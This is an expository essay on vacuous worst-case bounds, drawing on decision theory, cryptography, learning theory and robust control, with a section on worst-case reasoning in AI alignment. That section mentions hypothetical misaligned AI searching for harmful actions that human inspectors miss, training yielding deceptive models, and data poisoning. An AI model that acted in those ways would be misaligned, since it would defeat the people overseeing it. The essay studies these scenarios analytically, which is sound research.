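# Vacuous worst-case bounds and what robust control teaches about overconservatism

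## Worst-case models and the ideal optimizer as an upper bound

A worst-case bound is a limit on harm or loss that holds in every case a model admits. Engineers look for such bounds when they do not know exactly what conditions a design will face and have no probabilities they trust. Robust control relies on them to design controllers that keep working when a machine differs from its mathematical description. Robust optimization uses them to choose plans that hold up when the numbers behind them turn out to be wrong. Some writers on AI safety reason in the same way, taking an agent that never makes a mistake as their worst case and asking what could restrain it. The appeal in each field is that reality can be no worse than the model. But if the model is so pessimistic that every design fails in it, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but does not help anyone choose between designs.

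### Uncertainty sets and the maximin rule

In *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, Sniedovich considers the owner of a large public building who wants to protect it from natural disasters. The owner has listed five disaster scenarios and can choose one of five levels of protection, priced from $0 to $12 million. The table gives the total cost, including both protection and damage, in millions of dollars.

| Protection | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Worst total |
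|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| High | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Very high | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The five scenarios form the *uncertainty set*, the collection of cases that the model guards against. The maximin rule ranks the options by their worst outcomes and takes the one whose worst outcome is best. (Where the figures are costs, as here, the same rule goes by the name of minimax.) Running down the last column, the owner buys the very high level, and $12 million is then a worst-case bound: no scenario on the list can cost more. In symbols, if *x* is an option, *z* a case in the uncertainty set *Z*, and *ℓ(x, z)* the loss when the two meet, the rule picks the *x* that achieves

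min over *x* of ( max over *z* in *Z* of *ℓ(x, z)* ).

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give essentially this formula as the general form of a robust optimization problem.

The mathematician Abraham Wald brought the minimax rule into statistics in the 1940s. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, he used theorems about two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss to prove that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. The rule is still described as a game. Sniedovich has the decision maker move first, after which an imagined opponent called Nature picks the worst case for that move. This opponent represents a kind of ignorance in which the decision maker knows which cases are possible but not which are likely.

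The very high level beats the alternatives only in scenario 5. In the other four scenarios, every cheaper level would have left the owner better off. Sniedovich suggests treating the extra cost as an insurance premium, which seems fair as long as the owner really does care most about the worst case. But the premium depends heavily on which scenarios are in the set. Without scenario 5, the worst totals become 9, 8, 8, 6 and 12, and the rule picks the high level, at half the price. Because the rule gives no weight to likelihood, the decision whether to include scenario 5 largely determines which level the owner buys.

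*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes the same dependence for an investor who wants to avoid losing money under every combination of returns in a given set. A larger set generally means a smaller chance of a loss and a lower expected return.

### The ideal optimizer as a conservative model

Unlike a flood, an agent that chooses its actions can look for weak points in a design. The uncertainty set then contains the actions the agent might take, and the designer must bound how bad its choice could be without knowing how clever it is. The usual approach is to model the agent as an ideal optimizer, which always takes the best available action for its goal, with no limit on its reasoning. Let *A* be the actions open to the agent, *I* its information, and *u* the measure of success set by its goal. The ideal optimizer takes the action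 in *A* with the highest expected *u* given *I*. That highest expected value is *V\**.

The argument for treating this agent as a conservative model has two premises.

1. A real system can do no more towards a goal than an ideal optimizer with the same goal, information and means.
2. A safeguard that holds against the stronger agent holds against the weaker.

The first claim is true almost by definition, because whatever the real system does is one of the actions in *A*, and *V\** is the maximum over *A*. The claim is about expected results, so a careless gambler can still beat a perfect one by luck on a given night. It also holds only if the real system and the modelled agent have the "same means". If the real system can take an action that the modeller forgot to include in *A*, it can exceed the bound however perfect the modelled agent is.

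The second premise turns the comparison into a method. If the best safecracker in the world cannot open a safe with a given set of tools, neither can an amateur with the same tools. Likewise, a designer who can show that a safeguard keeps the ideal optimizer below some level of harm doesn't need to know how capable the real system is. This would be very useful for AI, because capability is hard to measure and tends to rise.

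In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky goes further and idealizes the agent's information and means as well as its reasoning. The test is whether an AI would cause bad outcomes if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot reliably bound an advanced agent's power, so its safety should not depend on a guess about what it cannot do. He compares this to NASA engineers finding that a certain alignment of four planets would crash their code and blow up a rocket's engines. They would call this a serious bug even if no such alignment were due for a century.

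Yudkowsky applies the Omni Test to the agent's own design, asking what the agent would do if it were omnipotent. He does not use the test to decide how strong containment should be, and could hardly do so, because no containment would hold an omnipotent agent. For containment measures, such as a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) around the computer, the entry uses a milder standard: they should work so long as the agent has "realistic amounts of power".

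The second premise is also limited to harms that grow with ability. A perfect driver never clips the gatepost, so a yard designed only for perfect drivers would have no bollards, and a learner could knock the gate down. Some safeguards also work only if the agent is capable enough, as a warning sign keeps out only people who can read it.

A modeller can fix this by making harm the ideal optimizer's goal. The ideal optimizer could then do on purpose anything that a clumsy system might do by accident, so the bound on expected harm also covers blunders. However, the bound is now the most harm that any system could do with the available means, and the calculation no longer uses what the designer knows about the real system's goal or skill.

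### Reasons for assuming the worst

The two premises explain why an ideal optimizer is a *safe* assumption, but not why anyone should plan for the worst when most cases are milder. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) separates several reasons for doing so that people working on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) tend to conflate. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wrote the post after noticing that he had conflated them himself.

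Sometimes the designer faces an opponent. If ten clever people inspect a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden harms, the AI will probably find a harmful one that they miss. The fact that harmful actions are a tiny fraction of all possible actions is not reassuring, because the AI is looking for them.

Sometimes there is no opponent, but most of the possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that more training paths lead to a deceptive AI model than to a robustly aligned one. If the argument is right, training will probably produce a deceptive model even though nothing in the procedure aims at deception.

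Researchers may also assume the worst for generality, since a solution that works under pessimistic assumptions also works in easier conditions, but not the reverse. Or they may want their work to make the most difference. On a simple model in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve, extra effort helps most where the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Someone who puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 10% should then work on situations that are worse than expected, and someone who puts it at 90% should work on situations that are better than expected. This reason therefore favours pessimistic assumptions only for people who start out fairly optimistic.

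Many small risks can also add up. Shlegeris does not think a terrorist is likely to join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data, but supposes there are perhaps a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If a hundred independent mishaps each had a 0.5% chance, at least one would happen about 39% of the time. The last item on the list, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is the planning fallacy. People's plans are generally too optimistic, so a correction towards pessimism is warranted on any subject.

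These reasons support different conclusions. Shlegeris relays Mary Phuong's distinction between believing that things *will* go badly and choosing to *work on* the cases where they do. A researcher who assumes the worst for generality or impact can agree that the worst is improbable, because neither reason is evidence that a real system will come close to the bound. The planning fallacy is evidence of a sort, but it supports only adding a margin to the forecast, which is far less pessimistic than assuming the most extreme case in the model.

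The case for a worst-case model is much stronger when there is an opponent. *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) explains why with an example from elementary statistics. Draw one number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that it exceeds 4 is about 0.003%. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the figure for both tails together, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Now draw *n* numbers and keep the largest. If *p* is the chance on a single draw, the chance that the largest exceeds 4 is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is about 3% for a thousand draws, about 96% for a hundred thousand, and almost 100% for a million. Each draw is still just as unlikely to exceed 4, but a large enough search will almost certainly find one that does.

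Shlegeris's own mistake had been to apply this reasoning to a process with no opponent. A powerful AI that is misaligned may search for ways through its training, so blocking only some of its strategies achieves very little. But the training procedure itself, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the model in small steps to reduce its errors. It does not search for models that would harm the developer. If some models would pass through training and then do great harm, the risk depends on how rare they are. If half of the models the procedure might find were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting an aligned one.

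Garrabrant would add that a search can do damage without being adversarial. If we draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will lie towards either end about equally often. Replacing 0.499 with 0.501 makes almost no difference. With a million numbers, however, the one we keep will almost certainly be next to 1 if we use 0.499 and next to 0 if we use 0.501. A tiny error in the target that is harmless under a weak search can determine the result of a strong one. Harms from a slightly mistaken goal can therefore grow with the optimizer's ability, and the second premise covers those that do.

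Still, the presence of an opponent only justifies assuming that the agent will take the worst action it can *find*, whereas an ideal optimizer takes the worst action that *exists*. Shlegeris allows for this difference when he lists ways a sceptic could answer the argument from an opponent. These include showing that no opponent is selecting the action, that bad actions do not exist, or that they are too hard for any adversary to find. The last answer is unavailable against an agent with unlimited reasoning, but whole fields of engineering depend on that answer.

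### An eavesdropper with limits

Cryptography is the clearest example of the argument from generality, and Shlegeris uses it to illustrate the argument. The cryptographers who invented public-key methods asked how two people could communicate privately when an eavesdropper reads every message between them. A cryptographer can defend this assumption as simple and convenient, even if hardly anyone is under such surveillance. Either it leads to a method that also works in every milder situation, or it shows that the two people must find some other way to keep the eavesdropper off the line.

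In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) assume that the opponent knows the general system in use. In the harshest attack they define, the opponent can also submit any number of chosen messages and examine the encrypted results. They recommend judging systems against the more formidable attacks, partly because these attacks are more realistic and partly because they make a system's strength easier to assess.

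In their scheme for agreeing on a secret key, everyone knows a prime number *q* and a base *α*. Each user picks a secret whole number *X* and publishes *Y*, the remainder when *α* to the power *X* is divided by *q*. When two users want to talk, each raises the other's published number to the power of his own secret and again takes the remainder, and both arrive at the same key. For instance, with *q* = 23 and *α* = 5, users with the secrets 3 and 7 publish 10 and 17, and both compute the key 14.

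An eavesdropper who sees 23, 5, 10 and 17 can recover the secrets by trying every exponent, which takes moments. With larger primes the two sides' work grows at very different rates. For a prime of about 200 binary digits, Diffie and Hellman put the user's work at no more than 400 multiplications and the eavesdropper's at roughly 10³⁰ operations, using the best method then known. They had no proof that a faster one was impossible, and said that a fast enough one would break the system. (Better methods did appear, and users moved to longer primes.)

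So the eavesdropper is a worst case in only some respects. It can read everything, but it cannot change the file of published numbers or carry out 10³⁰ operations. Without the limit on computation, the scheme fails, because the published numbers contain all the information needed to work out the key. Diffie and Hellman call such a system computationally secure and say that it would succumb to an attack with unlimited computation. They write that the one-time pad was the only system in common use that would survive such an attack, but that it is impractical for most purposes because it needs a random key as long as the message.

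An ideal optimizer that could read the same messages would be that unlimited attacker. It would break Diffie and Hellman's scheme as easily as the toy version with *q* = 23, even though the real scheme was a great advance in security and the toy protects nothing. Readers of Shlegeris's post objected that many worst-case assumptions make a problem impossible in this way, and in some arguments about AI the adversary has unlimited means as well as unlimited reasoning. What can a designer still learn from the worst case when nobody has stated what the adversary cannot do?

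## When a worst-case bound gives no guidance

If the adversary can do anything, a designer learns almost nothing from the worst case, because it is total loss for every design. Less extreme models can also produce vacuous bounds, in three ways.

A worst-case bound gives no guidance if it only repeats what everyone already knew. An engineer who proves that a pump's chance of failing is at most 1 has learned nothing about the pump, because no probability exceeds 1. A bound may also be informative but identical for every option. If a flood would put two metres of water in a house whichever of two doors the owner fits, knowing the depth may be useful, but it doesn't help her choose a door. Or the bounds may differ between options, while no option the designer can afford meets the required limit. A town that insists on a bridge certain to survive any earthquake can rank designs and still have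 none it can accept.

A worst-case bound that is the same for every option can mislead as well as fail to guide. Suppose Sniedovich's building owner adds a sixth scenario, a disaster that does $20 million of damage whatever protection she buys. If scenario 1 does no damage, as its figures suggest, the five levels of protection cost $0, $1, $3, $6 and $12 million. The worst-case totals are then $20, $21, $23, $26 and $32 million, so the maximin rule selects no protection. Protection would still help in the other scenarios, but the rule compares only the worst case, where the levels differ only in price.

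### A treatment that might help or harm

Around 1990, the economist Charles Manski worked out a bound that is informative for one question and vacuous for another. Suppose researchers want to know whether a treatment works, and each person's outcome is either success or failure. Half the population took the treatment, and the success rate was 0.8 among those who took it and 0.3 among those who did not. The difference of 0.5 may not be the effect of the treatment, because the people who took it may have been healthier to begin with. Manski asked what we can conclude from these figures if we assume nothing about who took the treatment or why.

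The effect is the success rate if everyone took the treatment, minus the success rate if nobody did. The researchers know how the treated half did with the treatment and how the other half did without it, but not how either half would have done under the opposite condition.

| | Part the data settle | Part they leave open | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.90 |
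| Nobody treated | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.65 |

The smallest possible effect is 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25, and the largest is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75.

The distance between these two ends is always 1, whatever the figures. If a share *p* of the population took the treatment, the first row is missing outcomes for the remaining 1 − *p*, and the second row is missing outcomes for the *p* who took it. Each missing outcome could be a failure or a success, so the two rows have widths of 1 − *p* and *p*, which add up to 1. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. A larger study of the same kind would not narrow it further.

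The range also always includes zero. With success rates *a* among the treated and *b* among the untreated, it runs from

−[*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*] to *p a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*),

and since all of these quantities lie between 0 and 1, the lower end is never above zero and the upper end never below it. There is a simple reason for this. Whatever the data look like, the treatment may do nothing to anyone. The people who succeeded with it would then have succeeded anyway, and those who failed without it would have failed with it too. In the example, the success rate would be 0.55 whether everyone took the treatment or nobody did.

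Someone who would pay for the treatment only if it added at least 0.8 to the success rate can decide against it, because the bound rules out an effect that large. But the bound doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the treatment helps or harms. A regulator who follows a strict form of the precautionary principle, and approves only treatments that cannot do harm on average, would need the lower end of the bound to be at least zero. With data of this kind, that happens only if every treated person succeeded and every untreated person failed.

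The regulator needs a different kind of knowledge. One fact about how people came to take the treatment can narrow the bounds more than a million extra patients would. If a coin toss decided who took it, the two groups should differ only by chance, and the estimated effect is 0.5. If a doctor can show that the treatment never harms anybody, the lower bound rises to zero. Manski warns, however, that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it grow stronger.

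### Error rates above 100%

Machine learning has produced many bounds that are literally vacuous. A generalization bound is a limit on how badly a trained model will do on new data, calculated from how it did on its training data. This is hard to calculate because training searches through an enormous number of possible models, and some will fit the examples by luck, as with Garrabrant's random draws. The classical solution is to prove a limit that holds for all the models at once, including whichever one training finds.

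A simple version shows the scale of the problem. Suppose training can choose among *N* models and uses *m* examples. Then, with 95% confidence, the error rate on new data from the same source is at most

training error + √[(ln *N* + ln 20) / 2*m*].

A small neural network might have a million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), each stored in 32 bits, which makes 2 to the power of 32 million possible networks. With 60,000 training examples, the square root comes to about 13.6. So even if the network makes no mistakes on those examples, the theorem guarantees only that it will be wrong at most 1,360% of the time. With that much data, the simple bound drops below 100% only for networks of about 5,400 parameters or fewer. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports that standard bounds often exceed 100% for deep networks and attributes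 this to their very large number of parameters.

An analyst who only wants to know how well a finished model works can more easily test it on fresh examples that played no part in training. This involves only one model, so *N* is 1, and with 10,000 fresh examples the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, again with 95% confidence. Researchers keep working on bounds from training data partly because they want to explain why large networks do well on new data at all, and partly because fresh examples can be scarce.

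One way to improve the classical bound is to weight the models unequally. Before seeing the data, the analyst spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible models, giving more to those that seem plausible. If training then finds a model with weight *P*, the term ln *N* becomes ln(1/*P*), which is much smaller if the analyst favoured that model. The PAC-Bayes framework extends this idea to a distribution of models, and it produced the best-known early success. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy searched for the distribution of network parameters that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports that the result was non-vacuous for a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

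That bound applies only to a stochastic network, whose parameters are drawn at random from the distribution, whereas people normally train a network once and then use it with fixed parameters. Later researchers obtained bounds for convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition) of up to 20 layers, but Than and Phan point out that many of these results are also for stochastic networks. Biggs and Guedj (2022) obtained bounds for networks with fixed parameters, but only for a special class with a single hidden layer.

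The counting problem is worse for language models. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that it arises even if the model's parameters never change and someone only searches for a good prompt, the text that instructs the model. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 words, the prompt is 20 words long, and the searcher tests prompts on 100 examples. There are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts, and the simple bound adds about 105 percentage points to the measured error. But most of those prompts are gibberish. If the bound instead weights prompts by their probability under a language model, and that model gives each word of a sensible prompt about one chance in eight, the addition falls to about 47 points, which is still large but no longer vacuous. The paper pursues this kind of improvement, but notes that such weights help only if they capture something real about the task.

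In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for large language models, including Meta's LLaMA2. They relied partly on quantization, rounding each parameter to one of a few values so that there are far fewer possible models to count. Than and Phan object that the LLaMA2 bound covers a version with 2 bits per parameter (four possible values) and may not hold for the original. Their own paper offers bounds for trained models without any modification. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) instead uses "certifiable surrogates", stand-in models for which a guarantee is possible. The original model can err only where the stand-in errs or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of those two rates. If the models rarely disagree, a good bound for the stand-in is nearly as good for the original.

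*Sparse Semantic Dimension* gives a bound that depends on the size of a dictionary of internal features instead of the number of parameters. Its results for two fairly small models show both the value and the limits of a non-vacuous bound. The losses are in bits per token (a word or part of a word), and lower is better.

| Model | Calibration samples | Measured loss | Bound on loss | Loss from random guessing |
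|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

A bound on the loss is vacuous here if it is no better than random guessing, and three of the four bounds are not vacuous. The bound for Gemma-2B falls below the loss from random guessing at about 28,000 samples, and the bound for GPT-2 Small does so at about 55,000. The larger model therefore needs fewer samples, although its parameter count would suggest that it needs more.

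Measured in bits, the improvement looks larger than it is. A loss of *k* bits is what a model would get by guessing evenly among 2ᵏ tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which gives the 15.62 bits for random guessing. Its measured loss is equivalent to guessing among about 165 tokens, but the bound with 200,000 samples guarantees only that it does as well as guessing among about 29,000. Ruling out anything worse is an achievement for the theory, but a buyer who needed a competent model would learn almost nothing from the bound.

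*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (July 2026) extends these methods to training in which a model receives rewards for answers that can be checked automatically.

A buyer might not care how large a bound is if it ranks models correctly. With 32,000 samples, GPT-2 Small's bound is worse than random guessing, but Gemma-2B had both a lower bound and a lower measured loss, so a buyer who chose by the bounds would have chosen correctly. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, and their losses are hard to compare because they tokenize text differently.

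One quantity can have a higher upper bound than another and still be smaller. For example, one network might have a bound of 800% and a true error rate of 2%, while another has a bound of 200% and a true error rate of 5%. Ranking networks by their bounds is reliable only if the bounds overstate the errors to a similar degree. Nagarajan and Kolter found in 2019 that some bounds for deep networks grew as they added training data, even though the networks' actual errors became rarer. Someone who relied on such a bound would conclude that it was better to train on less data. A numerically vacuous bound can still rank options correctly, but we need a separate reason to think that it does.

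### No free lunch

All of these bounds, including the one from fresh test examples, assume that new data come from the same source as the old. Without that assumption, worst-case reasoning about learning fails, as readers pointed out in the comments under Shlegeris's post. One argued that machine learning problems are usually impossible to solve under worst-case assumptions because of the no-free-lunch theorem.

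The theorem concerns a learner that knows nothing about how the cases it has seen relate to those it has not. Suppose three unseen cases remain, each with a yes or no answer, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Whatever the learner predicts, one of the eight sets makes all three predictions wrong, and the average number right across the eight is one and a half. A learner that has studied a million earlier examples does no better than one that tosses a coin, because every set of answers is compatible with what it has seen. Every method has the same worst case of three errors, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer one method to another.

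The same commenter accepted some worst-case assumptions. A researcher can assume the worst about one part of a problem and rely on statistics for the rest. The commenter had written a paper that made minimal statistical assumptions and assumed the worst about everything else, but even those assumptions turned out to be unreasonable, and the method was too brittle to use in practice.

Another commenter, davidad, interpreted the theorem the opposite way, as showing that worst-case problems are too *easy*. If no method has a better worst case than any other, every method is optimal by that criterion, including a brute-force search that tries possible answers one after another. To make progress, a researcher therefore has to ask how methods do on average, which is harder.

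jsteinhardt, in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, answered that finding the solution with the best worst case might well be easier, but that people want an acceptable solution, and the best worst-case solution will usually be "unacceptably bad". (He calls this "my point", so he probably wrote the first comment too.) He added that anything acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, since the average cannot be worse than the worst. Davidad agreed, and put the difference neatly. It is usually easier to optimize for the worst case than for the average, but it is necessarily harder to find something *good enough* in the worst case, and in machine learning it is typically impossible.

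If every option ends in disaster in the worst case, the maximin rule ranks them all equally, and none meets a standard that requires avoiding disaster in every case. Another decision rule may break the tie, but a designer who has to meet the standard can only do so by lowering it or showing that some of the cases cannot happen.

Another reply in the thread suggested a different goal. Its author wrote that nobody can make good predictions in the worst case, but that "achieving low regret in the worst case is sensible". He thought pursuing low regret was less useful than solving the problems at hand and trying the same methods tomorrow. He also hoped that getting a robot not to deliberately murder people would prove to be a similarly sensible worst-case goal, though he did not claim that anyone knew how to achieve it.

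### Minimax regret

Regret here is the difference between a person's loss and the smallest loss any available option would have given in the same case. The minimax regret rule, usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a developer can afford one of two safeguards, A or B, and does not know how capable the adversary is.

| Adversary | Loss with A | Loss with B | Regret with A | Regret with B |
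|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-powerful | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong | 20 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Weak | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Largest figure | 100 | 100 | 10 | 40 |

Under the maximin rule the safeguards tie, because the developer could lose 100 with either one. Under minimax regret he picks A. Nothing he could have bought would have helped against the all-powerful adversary, so his regret in that row is zero whichever he picks. In the other two rows, he could lose up to 10 more with A than with the best choice, and up to 40 more with B.

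The same method works for Sniedovich's building owner. Her sixth scenario, a disaster that does $20 million of damage at every level of protection, adds the same amount to every total, and the subtraction removes it. With or without that scenario, her largest regrets are 4, 3, 3, 6 and 12, from no protection to very high, so she minimizes her largest regret by buying the low or the medium level. Under the maximin rule, she would buy the very high level without the sixth scenario and no protection with it.

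With regret, the bound on Manski's treatment contains enough information to choose a policy, even though it doesn't show whether the effect is positive. If a health service treats everyone, its regret could be as high as 0.25, when the effect is −0.25. If it treats nobody, its regret could be as high as 0.75, when the effect is 0.75. Treating everyone is the better of these two policies, but treating a randomly chosen three-quarters of patients is better still. If the effect is 0.75, the untreated quarter miss out on 0.75 each, or 0.1875 per patient overall. If the effect is −0.25, the treated three-quarters lose 0.25 each, which is also 0.1875 overall. Manski has recommended dividing patients in this way when the evidence leaves the sign of an effect open.

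In machine learning, regret usually has a slightly different meaning, the shortfall from the best *fixed* strategy over a series of decisions. Suppose a forecaster with ten advisers must predict each day whether it will rain, and an adversary controls the weather. Nobody can guarantee good forecasts, but the forecaster can guarantee that he will do nearly as well, on average, as the best adviser. He starts by giving all ten the same weight, reduces the weight of every adviser who was wrong, and each day follows one at random, with probability proportional to weight. With *d* advisers, *T* days and a suitable rate of reduction, his expected number of mistakes exceeds the best adviser's by at most √(*T* ln *d* / 2). This bound holds even if the adversary knows the method, as long as it sets each day's weather without knowing which adviser the forecaster will follow that day.

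For ten advisers and 1,000 days, the formula gives about 34 extra mistakes, or 3.4% of the days. Over 100,000 days it gives about 339, or 0.34%. The formula assumes nothing about the weather, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule it out. But low regret only means that the forecaster does nearly as well as the best adviser. If that adviser is wrong half the time, the formula only guarantees that the forecaster will be wrong no more than about half the time.

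The same limit applies to the developer with two safeguards. Choosing A leaves him as exposed to an all-powerful adversary as before. That adversary also drops out of the comparison only if it causes the same loss with either safeguard. Suppose it causes a loss of 1,000 with A and 950 with B. The largest regret is now 50 with A and still 40 with B, so the developer should switch to B. His choice now depends on a small difference between two catastrophic losses, which may be the least reliable figures in the table. Like the maximin rule, minimax regret gives no weight to how likely each adversary is.

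Another objection is that regret depends on which options are on the list. Under the maximin rule, removing a level of protection that the owner would not have bought doesn't change her choice, because each level's worst total doesn't depend on the other levels. A level's regret, however, is measured against the other levels on the list. The table gives her largest regret, in millions of dollars, for the full list and for two shorter ones.

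| Protection | All five levels | Without "none" | Without "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | – | 3 |
| Low | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Very high | 12 | 11 | – |

With all five levels available, low and medium protection tie. If the building code forbids leaving the building unprotected, medium wins. If instead the supplier stops selling the very high level, low wins. She would never have chosen either of the removed levels, and removing them doesn't change how well low and medium protect the building.

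One defense of this is that a missed opportunity is a real loss, and whether the owner missed one depends on what she could have bought. That seems reasonable when the options come from a supplier's catalogue. It seems weaker when the people who draw up the options have a stake in the result, since they could sway the choice by adding a proposal they never expected anyone to adopt.

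## Why robust control became known for conservatism

Minimax regret changes how a designer compares options within a given uncertainty set, while control engineers have mostly worked on the set itself. Their field, robust control, is known for *conservatism*, the gap between the worst case a model allows and the worst that could really happen. The field also has some of the best tools for measuring that gap.

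Feedback means measuring what a machine is doing and using the measurement to correct it. For example, a cruise control reads the car's speed and opens the throttle when the speed drops. A feedback loop is stable if the effect of a small disturbance dies away. Corrections can also make the effect grow, as when someone adjusting a slow shower tap overshoots towards hot, then towards cold, by more each time. The *stability margin* is how much the machine can differ from the engineer's model before the loop becomes unstable.

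### An optimal controller with almost no margin

By the 1970s, engineers could compute the best possible controller for a machine they had modelled exactly. The standard method, LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian) control, assumes the machine obeys known linear equations with random noise. It minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty on control effort. An LQG controller estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements and acts on the estimate.

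Theorists had proved that a similar controller that measures the whole state directly always tolerates a factor-of-two error in the strength of its actuator (the part that applies the correction, like the throttle). In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, found a counterexample showing that no such guarantee holds when the controller has to estimate the state.

His machine has only two state variables, one input and one measurement. The designer chooses a weight *q* for errors and assumes a noise intensity *σ*. These determine the strength of the control action, *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*), and of the estimator's corrections, *k* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*). If the real actuator is *m* times as strong as the modelled one, the loop can be stable only if

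1 + (1 − *m*) *f k* > 0.

With *q* and *σ* both at 60, *f* and *k* are both 10, and the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% stronger than the model. With both settings at 9,996, the limit is about 0.01%. The loop also becomes unstable if the actuator is too weak, at about 7% below the modelled strength with the smaller settings and 1% with the larger ones. Increasing the settings further brings both margins arbitrarily close to zero. Doyle pointed out that engineers often increased these settings in the hope of making the controller less sensitive.

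So a controller can be optimal for its model and useless on a machine that differs from the model by a hundredth of a percent. Engineers therefore wanted methods that accounted for model error from the start. Doyle (1996) wrote in *Robust and optimal control* that the older guarantees had turned out to be "of no practical value" and that the whole notion of guaranteed margins was "a bit silly". As the counterexample shows, one reason is that the guarantee, though true, assumed the controller could measure everything, which real controllers seldom can. In 1978 Doyle had advised testing each design's margins separately.

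### The small-gain theorem and H-infinity design

George Zames had already proved a theorem in 1966 that covers errors in the model. Take a loop made of two parts that are each stable on their own. The gain of a part is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. The *small-gain theorem* guarantees that the loop is stable if

gain of the first part × gain of the second part < 1.

For example, if the product is 0.5 and a disturbance of size 1 enters the loop, it comes back with size at most 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, so the total cannot exceed 2. If the product is 1 or more, this argument gives no limit on the total.

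An engineer can apply the theorem by making one part the machine as modelled, *G*, and the other part the unknown error, *Δ*. Then she needs to know only the size of the error, and the condition becomes ‖*G*‖∞ × ‖*Δ*‖∞ < 1. The symbol ‖*G*‖∞ is the *H-infinity norm*, which for a part with one input and one output is simply its peak gain over all frequencies:

‖*G*‖∞ = max over *ω* of |*G*(*jω*)|,

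where *ω* is the frequency and |*G*(*jω*)| is the amplification at that frequency. H-infinity design chooses the controller that makes the relevant peak gain as low as possible. This is the same min-max calculation as in Sniedovich's table, with controllers as the options and frequencies as the cases. If a controller lowers the peak from 50 to 5, the theorem guarantees stability for errors ten times as large.

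### One spring and several kinds of error

A small example shows both how safe the theorem is and how much it can overstate a danger. A weight on a spring moves according to

*x*″ + 0.02*x*′ + (1 + *d*)*x* = 0.

Here *x* is the displacement, *x*′ the velocity and *x*″ the acceleration. The term 0.02*x*′ represents slight friction, and *d* is the error in the engineer's estimate of the spring's stiffness. If *d* is zero, the weight takes about 6.3 seconds to complete a swing and loses about 6% of its amplitude each time.

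If *d* is constant, the weight settles as long as *d* is greater than −1, because the spring still pulls it back towards the centre and friction removes the energy. A spring that is ten times too stiff makes the weight oscillate faster but does not make it unstable. The spring pushes the weight away only if *d* is below −1.

To apply the small-gain theorem, the engineer treats *dx* as an unknown force acting on the modelled machine. That machine turns a force into a displacement with gain

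1 / √[(1 − *ω*²)² + (0.02*ω*)²],

which peaks at about 50 when *ω* is close to 1, the natural frequency of the spring. The theorem therefore guarantees stability only if *d* is smaller than about 1/50, or 0.02, in either direction. A softening of the spring can in fact be 50 times larger than that, so the *slack factor*, the ratio between the bound and the true value, is 50. For a spring that is too stiff, there is no true limit at all.

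The discrepancy arises because the theorem uses the size of the unknown force but not its timing. Suppose the error is a force of 0.02*x* that arrives a quarter of a cycle late. It pushes in the direction of motion just hard enough to cancel the friction, and the weight swings forever. A constant error in stiffness cannot do this, because the extra force takes energy from the weight on the way out and returns the same amount on the way back.

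A stiffness that changes with time can add energy. When *d* varies as *h* cos 2*t*, at twice the natural frequency, oscillations can grow if *h* is large enough. *A Magnetic Torsional Pendulum for Exploring Forced Resonance, Parametric Resonance* (Xie, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives the threshold for this kind of instability as *h* = 2/*Q*, where *Q* is the *quality factor*, a measure of how little friction the system has. For the spring, *Q* is 1/0.02 = 50, so oscillations start to grow when *h* exceeds about 0.04. For this variation, the small-gain limit of 0.02 is too cautious by a factor of only two.

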